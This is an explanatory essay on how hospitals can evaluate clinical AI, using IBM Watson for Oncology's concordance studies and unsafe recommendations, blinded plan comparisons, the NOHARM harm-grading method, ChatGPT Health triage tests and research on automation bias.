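When most patients get the same treatment, even a system that uses no information about them will often agree with their doctors. Suppose doctors give 90 percent of patients a standard treatment and the rest an alternative, and a system recommends the two treatments at random in the same proportions. Both will pick the standard treatment for 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of patients and the alternative for 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, so they will agree on 82 percent of patients by chance.

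Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the doctors and the system in the example agree on 90 percent of patients, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The system picks the alternative for only five of every ten patients to whom the doctors give it. The patients given the alternative may well be the ones for whom a hospital most wants advice.

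In a real example, Kim and colleagues checked whether Watson's plans and the doctors' plans followed American guidelines, and nearly all did. Their counts imply that Watson and the doctors matched on this point for about 93 percent of patients, but chance alone would have produced about 90 percent, so kappa was only 0.255.

A low kappa does not prove that a system is bad. If nine patients in ten need the standard treatment, a good system will recommend it to them, and few other cases will remain in which it can show skill. Kappa also requires one answer each from the system and the doctors, so it does not suit Watson's lists of options very well. A hospital can avoid both problems by asking for separate results on unusual patients.

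### The case for measuring agreement

Norden made the case for these studies in IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* (2017). He wrote that oncologists often ask colleagues for a second opinion and may get several different answers, all of them reasonable. Some of these opinions change the plan, and others make the doctor more confident in it. He wanted doctors to use Watson in the same way. Survival takes years to study, and he told Business Insider that concordance was only the first thing IBM could measure fairly quickly, not "the ultimate endpoint".

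This is a sensible argument for doing a concordance study first. Such a study is cheap, can use old records, and exposes no patient to the software's advice. If the system often recommends treatments that no specialist would consider, the hospital can end the evaluation there, as the Danish hospital did.

Joel Selanikio defended Watson in *The Shaming of Watson* (2018). STAT had called it underwhelming that Watson recommended a treatment the doctors had already picked. Selanikio replied that a computer able to match a highly trained oncologist "more often than not" was a remarkable achievement. He conceded that IBM had hyped Watson relentlessly and that it needed more clinical validation. The pooled agreement rate of 52.7 percent is just high enough to support his "more often than not".

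IBM's reading of the disagreements is harder to defend. Watson and the Manipal board agreed in only 45 percent of metastatic breast cancer cases. "Watson wasn't wrong," Norden wrote in 2016. He said the doctors had often overridden sound recommendations because of a patient's circumstances, and described a patient of his own who wanted to avoid hair loss and nausea before her daughter's wedding. No doubt some of the disagreements were like that. But if IBM treats agreement as evidence that Watson is reliable and disagreement as evidence that it offered a good alternative, no result could count against the product.

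A concordance study can't show who was right when the doctors and the software disagree, or whether the software improves treatment. When the two agree, the patient gets the same treatment they would have had without the software, although the doctor may feel more confident. Treatment can improve only when they disagree, the software is right and the doctor changes the plan, but a concordance study counts those cases as failures.

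Selanikio's essay mentions a study that did look at what the software added. The University of North Carolina ran 1,000 past cases through Watson's genomic analysis, which found the same possible therapies as the hospital's tumour board 99 percent of the time. In about 300 patients, it also found potentially useful information that the board had missed. The study tested Watson's genomics product, so the result does not apply to Watson for Oncology. A buyer can still learn more from the extra findings than from the 99 percent agreement rate.

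Two studies also compared survival, and their results are easy to misread. Tian and colleagues found that patients lived an average of 30.0 months when Watson and the board had agreed and 16.4 months when they had not. But every patient had received the board's treatment, so nobody knows how the second group would have fared on Watson's. The first group also had more patients with early cancer, with about 21 percent at stage I or II, compared with 8 percent of the second. The difference in survival remained after adjusting for stage, but doctors may also depart from standard treatment because a patient is unusually ill in ways the data do not record. Aikemu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Shanghai and thought that older age and more complex disease probably explained much of it.

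### Judging plans without knowing who made them

In a better study, experts judge both plans without knowing which came from the software. Suwanvecho and colleagues did this at Bumrungrad, with funding from IBM. They compared 313 pairs of treatment plans. In each pair, the hospital's clinicians had chosen one plan without seeing Watson's advice, and Watson had marked the other as recommended. The plans were identical in 166 pairs. For the other 147, the researchers hid the source of each plan, put the plans in random order and gave them to a panel of the hospital's own cancer specialists.

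| The panel's verdict on the 147 differing pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both acceptable and roughly equal | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, the clinicians' preferred | 14 |
| Only Watson's acceptable | 19 |
| Only the clinicians' acceptable | 47 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

A concordance study would have reported only the 53 percent agreement. In the blinded comparison, the panel favoured the clinicians' plan in 61 of the pairs where the plans differed and Watson's in 37, and it rejected Watson's plan in 75 pairs and the clinicians' in 47. The paper's conclusion calls the numbers favouring each side "relatively equal", but that is true only of the 32 pairs in which both plans were acceptable and the panel preferred one.

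The 37 pairs are still the best evidence in any of these studies that Watson might have improved a patient's treatment. For one patient with advanced lung cancer, the panel thought Watson's choice of drug was more effective than the clinicians'. For another, aged 70, the clinicians had given only radiation to relieve symptoms, and the panel agreed with Watson that the patient should have had chemotherapy. But Watson's plan was more often the worse of the two, so a doctor would have needed to recognise which of its suggestions were good.

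The design had weaknesses that could have biased the result in either direction. "Acceptable" meant in line with the hospital's own practice, which gave its clinicians an advantage, but leaving out treatments that were unavailable in Thailand favoured Watson. The panel met in 2019 to judge treatments from 2017 and 2018, so some plans it rejected on both sides may have been reasonable at the time. It also never reviewed the 166 identical plans. The study counted them all as acceptable, even though the panel had rejected both plans in 28 of the pairs it did see.

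A hospital could improve on this by using specialists from elsewhere as judges, showing them some of the identical plans as well, and asking them how much harm each unacceptable plan might cause. The basic method dates back to at least 1979, when infectious disease experts judged a computer's choice of antibiotics in a blinded evaluation cited by Suwanvecho and colleagues.

### Language models and tumour boards

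Researchers now run similar comparisons with language models. Dogan, Bartin and colleagues (2025), in *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards*, tested ChatGPT-4o (also called ChatGPT-4.0 in the paper) on 100 patients at a Turkish hospital between November 2024 and January 2025. A doctor who did not know the multidisciplinary board's decision wrote up each case, and the model proposed a plan from that write-up alone.

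The paper reports a "high concordance rate of 76.4%", but this figure is a kappa of 0.764. The table of decisions shows that the model and the board agreed on 84 of the 100 patients, while chance would have produced about 32 agreements. Relative to chance, this is much stronger agreement than the 93 percent match on guidelines in the Korean colorectal study, where chance alone would have produced 90 percent.

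The task was also much easier than Watson's. The researchers sorted every plan into broad categories such as surgery, radiotherapy or treatment before surgery. If the board and the model both chose treatment before surgery, that counted as a match even if the drugs differed. Watson usually had to name the same drugs as the doctors to match, so the scores of 84 percent here and 46 percent in India don't show that ChatGPT-4o was the better cancer adviser.

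Some of the 16 disagreements were serious. The board wanted 45 patients to have treatment before any surgery, but the model recommended immediate surgery for eight of them. One of the eight had pancreatic cancer that the board considered inoperable because it had grown into blood vessels. Board members had looked at the scans together, while the model had only a written summary. That may explain some of the mistakes, but a hospital that gave the model the same kind of summary would face the same risk.

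The problem of long lists has also come back with ChatGPT. Dogan and colleagues describe an earlier study of head and neck cancer in which the board gave at most two options per patient, ChatGPT-3.5 gave more, and ChatGPT-4.0 gave the most. The newer model could have matched the board more often just by listing more treatments.

The 2026 review lists 15 studies of language models, ten of them from Germany. They tested versions of ChatGPT from 3.5 to 4o, along with Claude-3-Opus, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Bard. The largest study had 171 patients, and half of the studies had 20 or fewer. If a model agrees with a board on 18 of 20 patients, the true rate of agreement could be from about 70 to 97 percent. The review's search ended in February 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models, which may do considerably better.

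A hospital could also run its own blinded comparison on recent cases. A specialist would recognise a language model's long, polished paragraphs at once, so somebody should first reduce both plans to the same short form, giving only the drugs, doses and order of treatment. This precaution mattered less with Watson.

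## Testing for dangerous answers

Most concordance studies did not separate harmless disagreements from dangerous ones. By the summer of 2017, IBM knew that some of Watson for Oncology's advice was unsafe.

### What IBM's specialists and customers found

In slides dated June 26 and July 27, 2017, which STAT quoted a year later, Andrew Norden reported that IBM's medical specialists and customers had identified "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". He called the advice "often inaccurate" and raised "serious questions" about how IBM built the product's content and about the underlying technology.

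Some of the advice conflicted with the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which American oncologists routinely consult. Norden traced the conflicts to Memorial Sloan Kettering, whose preferences sometimes reflected an "unconventional interpretation of evidence". A specialist hospital can have good reasons to depart from a guideline, and doing so isn't necessarily dangerous.

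A doctor at Jupiter, a hospital in Florida, told IBM executives, "We can't use it for most cases," and added that the hospital had bought Watson for marketing and in the hope that it would improve. Staff there were describing Watson to patients as a worldwide consultation. IBM employees, including developers and oncologists, had "confided" to Norden that the product was "very limited". That June, Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, told STAT that she would "have a revolt" among doctors if she took it away. Some doctors may well have told her so, but a buyer who spoke only to her would not have heard the criticism from the Jupiter doctor or IBM's own employees.

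Norden also criticized the concordance studies, which he said IBM had designed "in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". The second review at Manipal, which could only raise the agreement rate, fits that description. Norden expected sophisticated customers to ask whether the product improved costs, quality of care or compliance with guidelines, and he thought it unlikely to improve any of them. He also warned that a rigorous study could be "embarrassing at best", with serious consequences for the business at worst. His warning suggests that Yoon Sup Choi was right when he guessed, from outside the company, that IBM had little to gain from a proper trial.

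### A patient with lung cancer and severe bleeding

Norden's best-known example was a 65-year-old man newly diagnosed with lung cancer who had signs of serious bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug that slows tumours by blocking the growth of new blood vessels.

Bevacizumab was a plausible choice for the cancer. The drug's label from the US medicines regulator, the FDA (2013), lists a common form of lung cancer among the approved uses. But the label also has a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, about haemorrhage. Doctors should not give the drug to a patient who is already bleeding seriously, because it can make the bleeding fatal.

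IBM had presented Watson as able to handle this kind of conflict. Fortune (2016) reported from a demonstration that the system's rankings took account of a patient's other illnesses and contraindications (facts about a patient that rule out a treatment). Perhaps nobody had entered the bleeding in a form the software could use, or perhaps the software had the fact and ranked the drug highly anyway. STAT's account does not establish which happened. IBM would have to change the data entry in the first case and the recommendations in the second.

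Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the recommendation came from IBM's system testing and that no real patient had received it. The hospital said this showed the importance of testing, and of a tool that supplements a doctor's judgement instead of replacing it. That is a fair point, since testing is meant to find dangerous answers before they reach patients. But hospitals were already using the product in 2017, and the reply doesn't settle whether their version had the same fault. The hospital's spokeswoman, Caitlin Hool, also maintained that Watson "provides safe treatment options", which is hard to reconcile with the slides.

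IBM disputed STAT's account and pointed to its software updates. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) quotes the company's statement, in which IBM also said that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products, which had "supported care for more than 84,000 patients".

STAT found no mention of patient harm in the documents. Other outlets turned this into a stronger claim. Healthcare Dive wrote that no patients had died as a result of the advice, and Morris wrote that no patients were harmed. Nobody has reported a harmed patient, but the documents were slides about the product's quality, which are unlikely to mention one. Doctors may also not connect a patient's death to the software's recommendation if, for example, he had advanced lung cancer and bled to death.

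The slides also can't provide an error rate. "Multiple examples" might mean five in 50 cases or five in 50,000. Outsiders do not know how many cases the specialists checked, how they chose them or how they distinguished unsafe answers from merely incorrect ones. People tend to report the most shocking answers, so the examples that reached Norden may not have been typical. The slides are good evidence that IBM knew of serious faults while selling the product, but they don't show that Watson made dangerous recommendations more often than oncologists did, because nobody had counted them for either.

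### Grading each error by the harm it could do

To get a rate, reviewers first have to agree on what to count. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, provide a grading method that a hospital can copy on a smaller scale. For each patient in their test, they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up visit. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, then independently rated every action from 1 to 9:

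| Rating | Meaning | Error if the system does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The patient needs this | Severe, by omission |
| 8 | Clearly appropriate | Moderate, by omission |
| 7 | Appropriate | Mild, by omission |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Mild, by wrong advice |
| 2 | Clearly inappropriate | Moderate, by wrong advice |
| 1 | Dangerous | Severe, by wrong advice |

An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe; otherwise it received a lower grade. In the overall score, one severe error counted as much as 24 mild ones. A hospital might choose other weights, but its specialists should write down the necessary and forbidden actions before they see the software's answers. Otherwise, a reviewer who reads a fluent answer can come to think that a missing step did not matter much.

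Omissions need this preparation most, because nothing in the answer looks wrong. A plan can name the right chemotherapy but leave out the hepatitis B test that should come before it. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of six language models, scored harm from omissions and harm from wrong advice separately. Average omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while no model averaged more than 0.61 for wrong advice. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored only 0.09 for wrong advice but 1.13 for omissions, so a reviewer who looked only for wrong advice would have thought it nearly harmless. Anthropic's Opus did the scoring and also had the lowest omission score, which is a reason to treat the ranking with caution.

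The cases should include patients like the man with lung cancer, for whom the usual treatment conflicts with another fact in the record. Reviewers can enter his case twice, with and without the bleeding. If the software recommends bevacizumab both times, it isn't using the fact that should rule the drug out. Some records should also contradict themselves, for example by listing a blood thinner that a doctor's note says the patient has stopped taking. The right response may be to ask which is true, and a system that picks one without asking has made an error even if it picks correctly.

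### How many cases a test needs

If reviewers read 100 randomly chosen cases and find no severe error, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 100, by the rule used earlier for Pieces Technologies' summaries. A rate of 3 percent among the 84,000 patients in IBM's statement would mean severe errors for about 2,500 people.

| Cases reviewed, with no severe error | Highest rate still plausible | Severe errors among 84,000 patients at that rate |
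|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2,520 |
| 300 | 1% | 840 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 252 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 84 |

This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for Watson, because IBM's figure combined two products, "supported care" does not mean that a doctor followed the advice, and IBM never published a test of this kind. It does show why finding no severe errors in 100 cases should not reassure anyone about a product for tens of thousands of patients. Ruling out a severe-error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no severe errors. If reviewers find one, they need about 4,700 cases in all to support the same claim.

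Few hospitals can review 3,000 answers, which would take a specialist 500 hours at ten minutes each. A hospital can learn more from a smaller test by concentrating on the patients most at risk. Suppose one patient in 50 has a condition that rules out a standard drug. A random sample of 100 patients would include about two of them. If the hospital instead tests the system on 100 patients with the condition and finds no severe errors, the severe error rate within that group is probably below 3 percent, so the group adds at most about 0.06 percentage points to the overall rate. This test covers only the dangers someone thought to include, so the hospital still needs some randomly chosen cases.

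Rewording a case also adds less information than finding a new patient. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each of their 100 cases, for 1,100 test items. They measured how closely results on versions of the same case resembled each other, on a scale where 0 means no resemblance and 1 means identical results, and got values between 0.5 and 0.85. A standard formula gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

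> independent cases = total items ÷ (1 + (versions per case − 1) × resemblance)

The 1,100 items include 11 versions of each case, so they provide only about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases. A supplier that advertises a test on thousands of questions should therefore say how many different patients those questions describe.

### Severe errors in the NOHARM test

Wu and colleagues took their cases from a common kind of exchange in American medicine, in which a family doctor who is unsure what to do writes to a specialist, who replies after reading the record. Doctors chose ten cases in each of ten specialties from 4,356 such exchanges at Stanford and changed details to hide the patients' identities. A panel of 29 doctors, 23 of them specialists, gave 12,747 ratings to 4,249 possible actions.

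The version from mid-2026 reports results for 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. If a doctor had followed the advice exactly, the best system would have led to a potential severe error in 2.9 percent of cases and the worst in 24.6 percent. Omissions accounted for more than 80 percent of the severe errors. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates, and the differences among the four could be due to chance.

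In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, but wanted to continue the treatment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and involving her oncologist and an allergy specialist. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the infusion more slowly, with other drugs to reduce the reaction. Much like Watson's bevacizumab advice, Gemini's advice suited the cancer but gave too little weight to a danger already in the record.

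The researchers also calculated that recommending nothing would be a severe error in 37 percent of the cases. The worst system's rate of severe errors was two-thirds of that, and the best system's was about a thirteenth.

For comparison, 101 generalist doctors each wrote plans for six of the cases. Those who used ordinary references without AI scored lower than those with access to AI, and both groups scored below the leading models used alone. This is good evidence that the models can produce more complete plans than a generalist on difficult referrals. But the comparison used the overall weighted score, so it doesn't show how often the doctors made severe errors. The marking also favored plans that stated every step. An AI grader often counted a step as missing if the plan only implied it, and many omissions concerned follow-up or advice to the patient, which a doctor writing a brief plan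 may take for granted.

The AI grader seems reasonably trustworthy. On 1,410 judgements, it agreed with three doctors about as well as they agreed with one another (kappa of 0.80 versus 0.78). But the percentages describe hard outpatient questions from one medical centre, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of harm in practice. They also rest on 100 patients, so a rate of 3 in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 8 percent.

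A system's score could also depend on how the researchers used it. All the systems did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice. Asking for a complete answer improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, probably because the tools already had detailed instructions from their makers. Every system tested both ways scored lower when people typed cases into the finished product by hand than it did in automated testing. The two kinds of test took place at different times, so updates may explain part of the gap. Developers have since released stronger models, which may well give dangerous answers less often, but a hospital would need a new test to know.

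### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

In the NOHARM test, the advice goes to a doctor before it reaches the patient. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, for people asking about their own symptoms, who may have nobody to check the answer. Within days of the launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

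The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient repeated a misleading opinion, such as a friend's reassurance that it was nothing serious. In each of the 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three doctors had set the right answers using published guidelines. No doctors took the test, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT Health did better or worse than they would have.

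In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 percent), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. That figure made headlines, but all 64 responses came from four written cases about two conditions. Of the 33 errors, 28 concerned an asthma attack that the patient's inhaler had not relieved. In one version, ChatGPT Health described the raised carbon dioxide in the patient's blood as an early sign of poor breathing, then advised waiting partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". The other five errors concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic.

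The researchers separately tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding those to the original 64 responses would lower the error rate from 52 to 17 percent. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses emergencies in actual use, because the researchers chose which conditions to test. One of the researchers, Girish Nadkarni, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the trouble came in complicated cases with an "element of time". A hospital could apply that finding by testing more conditions that start mildly and worsen within hours.

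A safeguard for people with suicidal thoughts also worked inconsistently. ChatGPT Health was supposed to show a banner with a crisis line, but it did so in only four of 14 written cases. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none of 16 when the message also included normal blood results, which had no bearing on the danger. A tester who tried only the shorter message would have concluded that the safeguard worked.

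OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions. It added that only a limited number of users had access and that it was still improving the product's safety. The objection has some force, since the test's instructions forbade clarifying questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would get worse results because they leave out symptoms and misapply good advice, but written cases can't settle that question.

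Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, investigated part of OpenAI's objection. They gave the study's 60 basic cases to six general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and changed how the patient wrote and how the model had to answer. On the same four emergency cases, the error rate depended heavily on the format:

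| Patient's message | Model's answer | Emergency responses scored as too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording | In its own words | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | In its own words | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

The answers behind the 50 percent do not clearly confirm the original result. For the ketoacidosis case without blood results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, get medical care that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The scale has no level for "today", so the graders put this advice under "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers judged 20 of 23 to be safe. The same doctor's own choice of urgency fell within the official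 range in only six of 15 disputed cases, so some of the measured error was disagreement between doctors.

Forcing a model to choose a letter can also create errors. In an earlier experiment by the same team, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency letter for an asthma case in only four of 25 tries. It recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words.

The retest makes the 52 percent figure much less convincing as a measure of danger, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The researchers could not test the product itself because it was not available in their region, and one doctor reviewed a small sample. The asthma case without measurements also scored badly in every format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend tests that answer a model's questions with the same scripted replies each time. A hospital that runs such a test should record how many hours the advice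 would delay treatment, and have a doctor read the exact words the patient would see.

The models' stated confidence cannot replace such a review. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6 percent of 1,665 answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency. Watson's quiz engine could avoid errors by not answering when its confidence was low, but a hospital that withheld the chatbots' less confident answers would have caught none of those 23 errors.

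### Setting the limit before the results arrive

A hospital should decide in advance how many severe errors it will accept, and write down that number, the definition of an error, and the names of the people who will judge. The limit is easiest to agree on before the hospital signs a contract. After a disappointing result, everyone involved has a reason to explain the errors away, and Norden's warning about an embarrassing study shows how much stronger that reason becomes once a company is selling the product.

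A test that allows no errors can reject a good system. Suppose a hospital's limit is one severe error per 1,000 cases, and a product makes one per 3,000. The product has only about a 37 percent chance of completing a 3,000-case test without a severe error. If the hospital instead allows up to three severe errors in about 7,750 cases, the product passes about 74 percent of the time, and the hospital is just as well protected against a product at the limit. This requires reviewing more than twice as many cases, which is a strong argument for hospitals to pool their tests.

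The limit should also depend on how patients fare now. If the hospital's own doctors would make a severe error in 2 percent of the same cases, a system with a rate of 1 percent could be an improvement. The hospital can measure both rates by adding severity grades to a blinded comparison like the one at Bumrungrad. For a clinic with no specialist within reach, the fair comparison may be with a long wait for advice, which also leads to severe errors when patients go without treatment they need.

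Some errors justify stopping the test even if they occur only once. A recommendation that violates a drug's boxed warning is one example, because the same fault could affect every patient with that condition. The supplier should find the cause, and the hospital should then test the repaired version on cases the supplier has not seen. Wu and colleagues showed why unseen cases are needed by training a small model on the 30 percent of their cases that they had made public. The model scored almost perfectly on those cases and clearly worse on the 70 percent they had kept private.

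## Testing the system with the people who will use it

Advice affects a patient only if somebody acts on it. The NOHARM test calculates error rates as if doctors followed all the advice, but real doctors ignore some, misread some, and follow some that they should have questioned. A hospital therefore needs to measure the decisions people make with a system as well as the system's answers. In 2017 IBM's executives said they were pursuing studies of how Watson affected doctors and patients, but they had completed none.

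### The parachute argument

People who knew Watson disagreed about whether it needed a clinical trial. Andrew Norden of IBM thought Watson, like a parachute, didn't need one. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, told STAT that a seller should have to "prove that there's safety and efficacy" before using such a system on patients. Uhn Lee, who ran the Watson programme at Gil Medical Center in South Korea, expected AI to reach every field of medicine and asked, "why don't we just start early?"

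The commercial risk Yoon Sup Choi describes may explain why IBM ran no trial, but it doesn't affect whether patients needed one. Lee gives a good reason to gain experience with AI, which a hospital can also do by taking part in a trial.

Norden's comparison comes from an old joke among medical researchers. *Clinical Animal Behaviour*, a textbook, recounts that Smith and Pell searched for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They invited the most radical believers in such trials to volunteer for one. Yeh and colleagues later ran the trial, asking 92 people to jump from a plane, and 23 agreed. The plane was parked on the ground, so parachutes made no difference to the rate of serious injury.

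A trial of medical software can miss a real benefit if it enrols people who don't need the software's help. For example, a trial of Watson among the cancer specialists at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida would probably have found little benefit, even if Watson was helping patients elsewhere.

A few treatments do have effects almost as obvious as a parachute's. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses dostarlimab, an immunotherapy drug given to patients with one type of rectal cancer, without a comparison group. The cancer disappeared on every standard test in all of the first 12 patients, and none of them needed surgery, chemotherapy or radiation. If an older drug made the cancer disappear in a quarter of such patients, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be about 1 in 17 million. Most medical treatments have much smaller effects, and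 randomised trials are most useful for detecting those.

The blinded comparison in Thailand showed no improvement large enough to be obvious without a comparison group, so Watson's benefit, if it had one, was smaller than that.

Norden was right that doctors accept many practices without a randomised trial. But *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* found 396 "medical reversals", accepted practices that failed when researchers tested them. Those failures are a reason to test more of medicine, including its software.

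### Watson in doctors' hands

Norden co-wrote the study that came closest to testing Watson with its users. McNamara and colleagues asked ten cancer doctors who did not specialise in breast cancer to choose treatments for breast cancer patients described on paper. The doctors then saw Watson's options and chose again. The share of their choices that Watson recommended or offered for consideration rose from 75.5 to 95.3 percent. The rest, which Watson marked as not recommended, fell from 83 of 339 choices to 16. Three breast cancer specialists did the same task, and their share hardly changed, going from 89.7 to 88.5 percent.

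McNamara and colleagues concluded that Watson had improved the novices' decisions, but they had measured only agreement with Watson. The novices changed their minds in 39 percent of cases, and any move towards Watson's options counted as an improvement. For one 85-year-old patient with cancer in five lymph nodes, all three specialists chose a chemotherapy combination, while Watson recommended hormone treatment. The study would have counted a novice who switched from the specialists' choice to Watson's as having improved.

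The study also had no control group. The novices reviewed every case a second time, but no similar doctors did so with an ordinary guideline. Watson's screen also displayed survival figures from a company called Cota, and those figures may have caused some of the changes. Staff from both Cota and IBM were among the study's authors. The results are good evidence that Watson could substantially change non-specialists' choices. To find out whether the changes were improvements, the researchers could have asked outside specialists to judge both sets of choices without knowing which came first.

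At Gil Medical Center, Watson seems to have influenced senior doctors too. Scientific American reports that each patient sat in a room with five doctors and a flat-screen television showing Watson's options and their survival rates. Patients also received a packet with the possible treatments and relevant articles. Korean medicine traditionally gave priority to the senior doctor's opinion. Lee said that junior doctors could now point to the screen, and that it would be humiliating for a senior colleague to keep arguing against the evidence on it.

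This could do a lot of good when a senior doctor is out of date and nobody dares to say so, but it puts the same pressure on a senior doctor who is right. A surgeon with sound local reasons for departing from American practice would have had to defend that plan against a screen of survival figures, in front of the patient. Lee was describing a programme he ran, and he did not report how often the screen changed a plan or whether the changes helped.

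The generalists at UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia followed nearly all of Watson's suggestions. In the Thai study, about 76 percent of Watson's plans were rated acceptable, compared with 85 percent of those from the Thai hospital's own specialists. As a rough illustration, suppose Watson did equally well in Mongolia, and the generalists there would have chosen an acceptable plan for 50 patients in 100 without it. Always following Watson would have raised that number to about 76, while it would have lowered the Thai specialists' number from 85 to about 76.

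This makes Songdo the best case for Watson. But in the same example, the other 24 patients would also have received Watson's plan, because no doctor at the hospital was trained to recognise that it was wrong. Norden told STAT that no computing system was ready for cancer care "without a measure of expert human oversight". Songdo had no such expert, which left the patients who could gain most from Watson least protected from its mistakes.

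A follow rate of nearly 100 percent also can't show whether the doctors had considered each suggestion and agreed with it, or had stopped checking. The hospital could have found out with fairly little effort by having its doctors write down their own plans before seeing Watson's, and asking a specialist abroad to review a sample of both.

### When people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

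| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The experimenters had invented the suggestions and made almost a third of the later ones wrong, so we can't use the figures to predict how often a real product would mislead a radiologist.

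Doctors made this kind of mistake with ordinary equipment long before language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases and gave patients unnecessary drugs in 10 percent.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI advice more often, and that people defer more when the advice is harder to check. Both findings are especially worrying for a hospital like Songdo. Adding an explanation doesn't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer.

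People are also poor at noticing when advice has misled them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* studied 185 medical students. After using AI, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. A hospital can survey its doctors to learn whether they feel a tool affects their decisions, but it has to check the decisions to learn whether they got better.

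### Members of the public with a chatbot

A chatbot's user may have no medical training. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 adults in Britain between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten invented scenarios about an illness at home, chose a level of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it. The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

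Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people using the models. Each of the four groups chose the right level of care in roughly 43 percent of cases.

The transcripts show that the models' knowledge was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations with participants, partly because people left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the person never added more symptoms. More was lost when people gave their final answers, which often did not include the right suggestion, perhaps because they couldn't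 tell which one it was. The models offered about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of those were correct.

The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human users would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80 percent on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20 percent. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did, and had difficulty with different scenarios.

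The models are now old, and the participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to act out a story. Newer models may be better at asking for missing facts. But much of the loss in accuracy came from what people typed and how they understood the replies, so a model with a higher exam score would not necessarily fix it.

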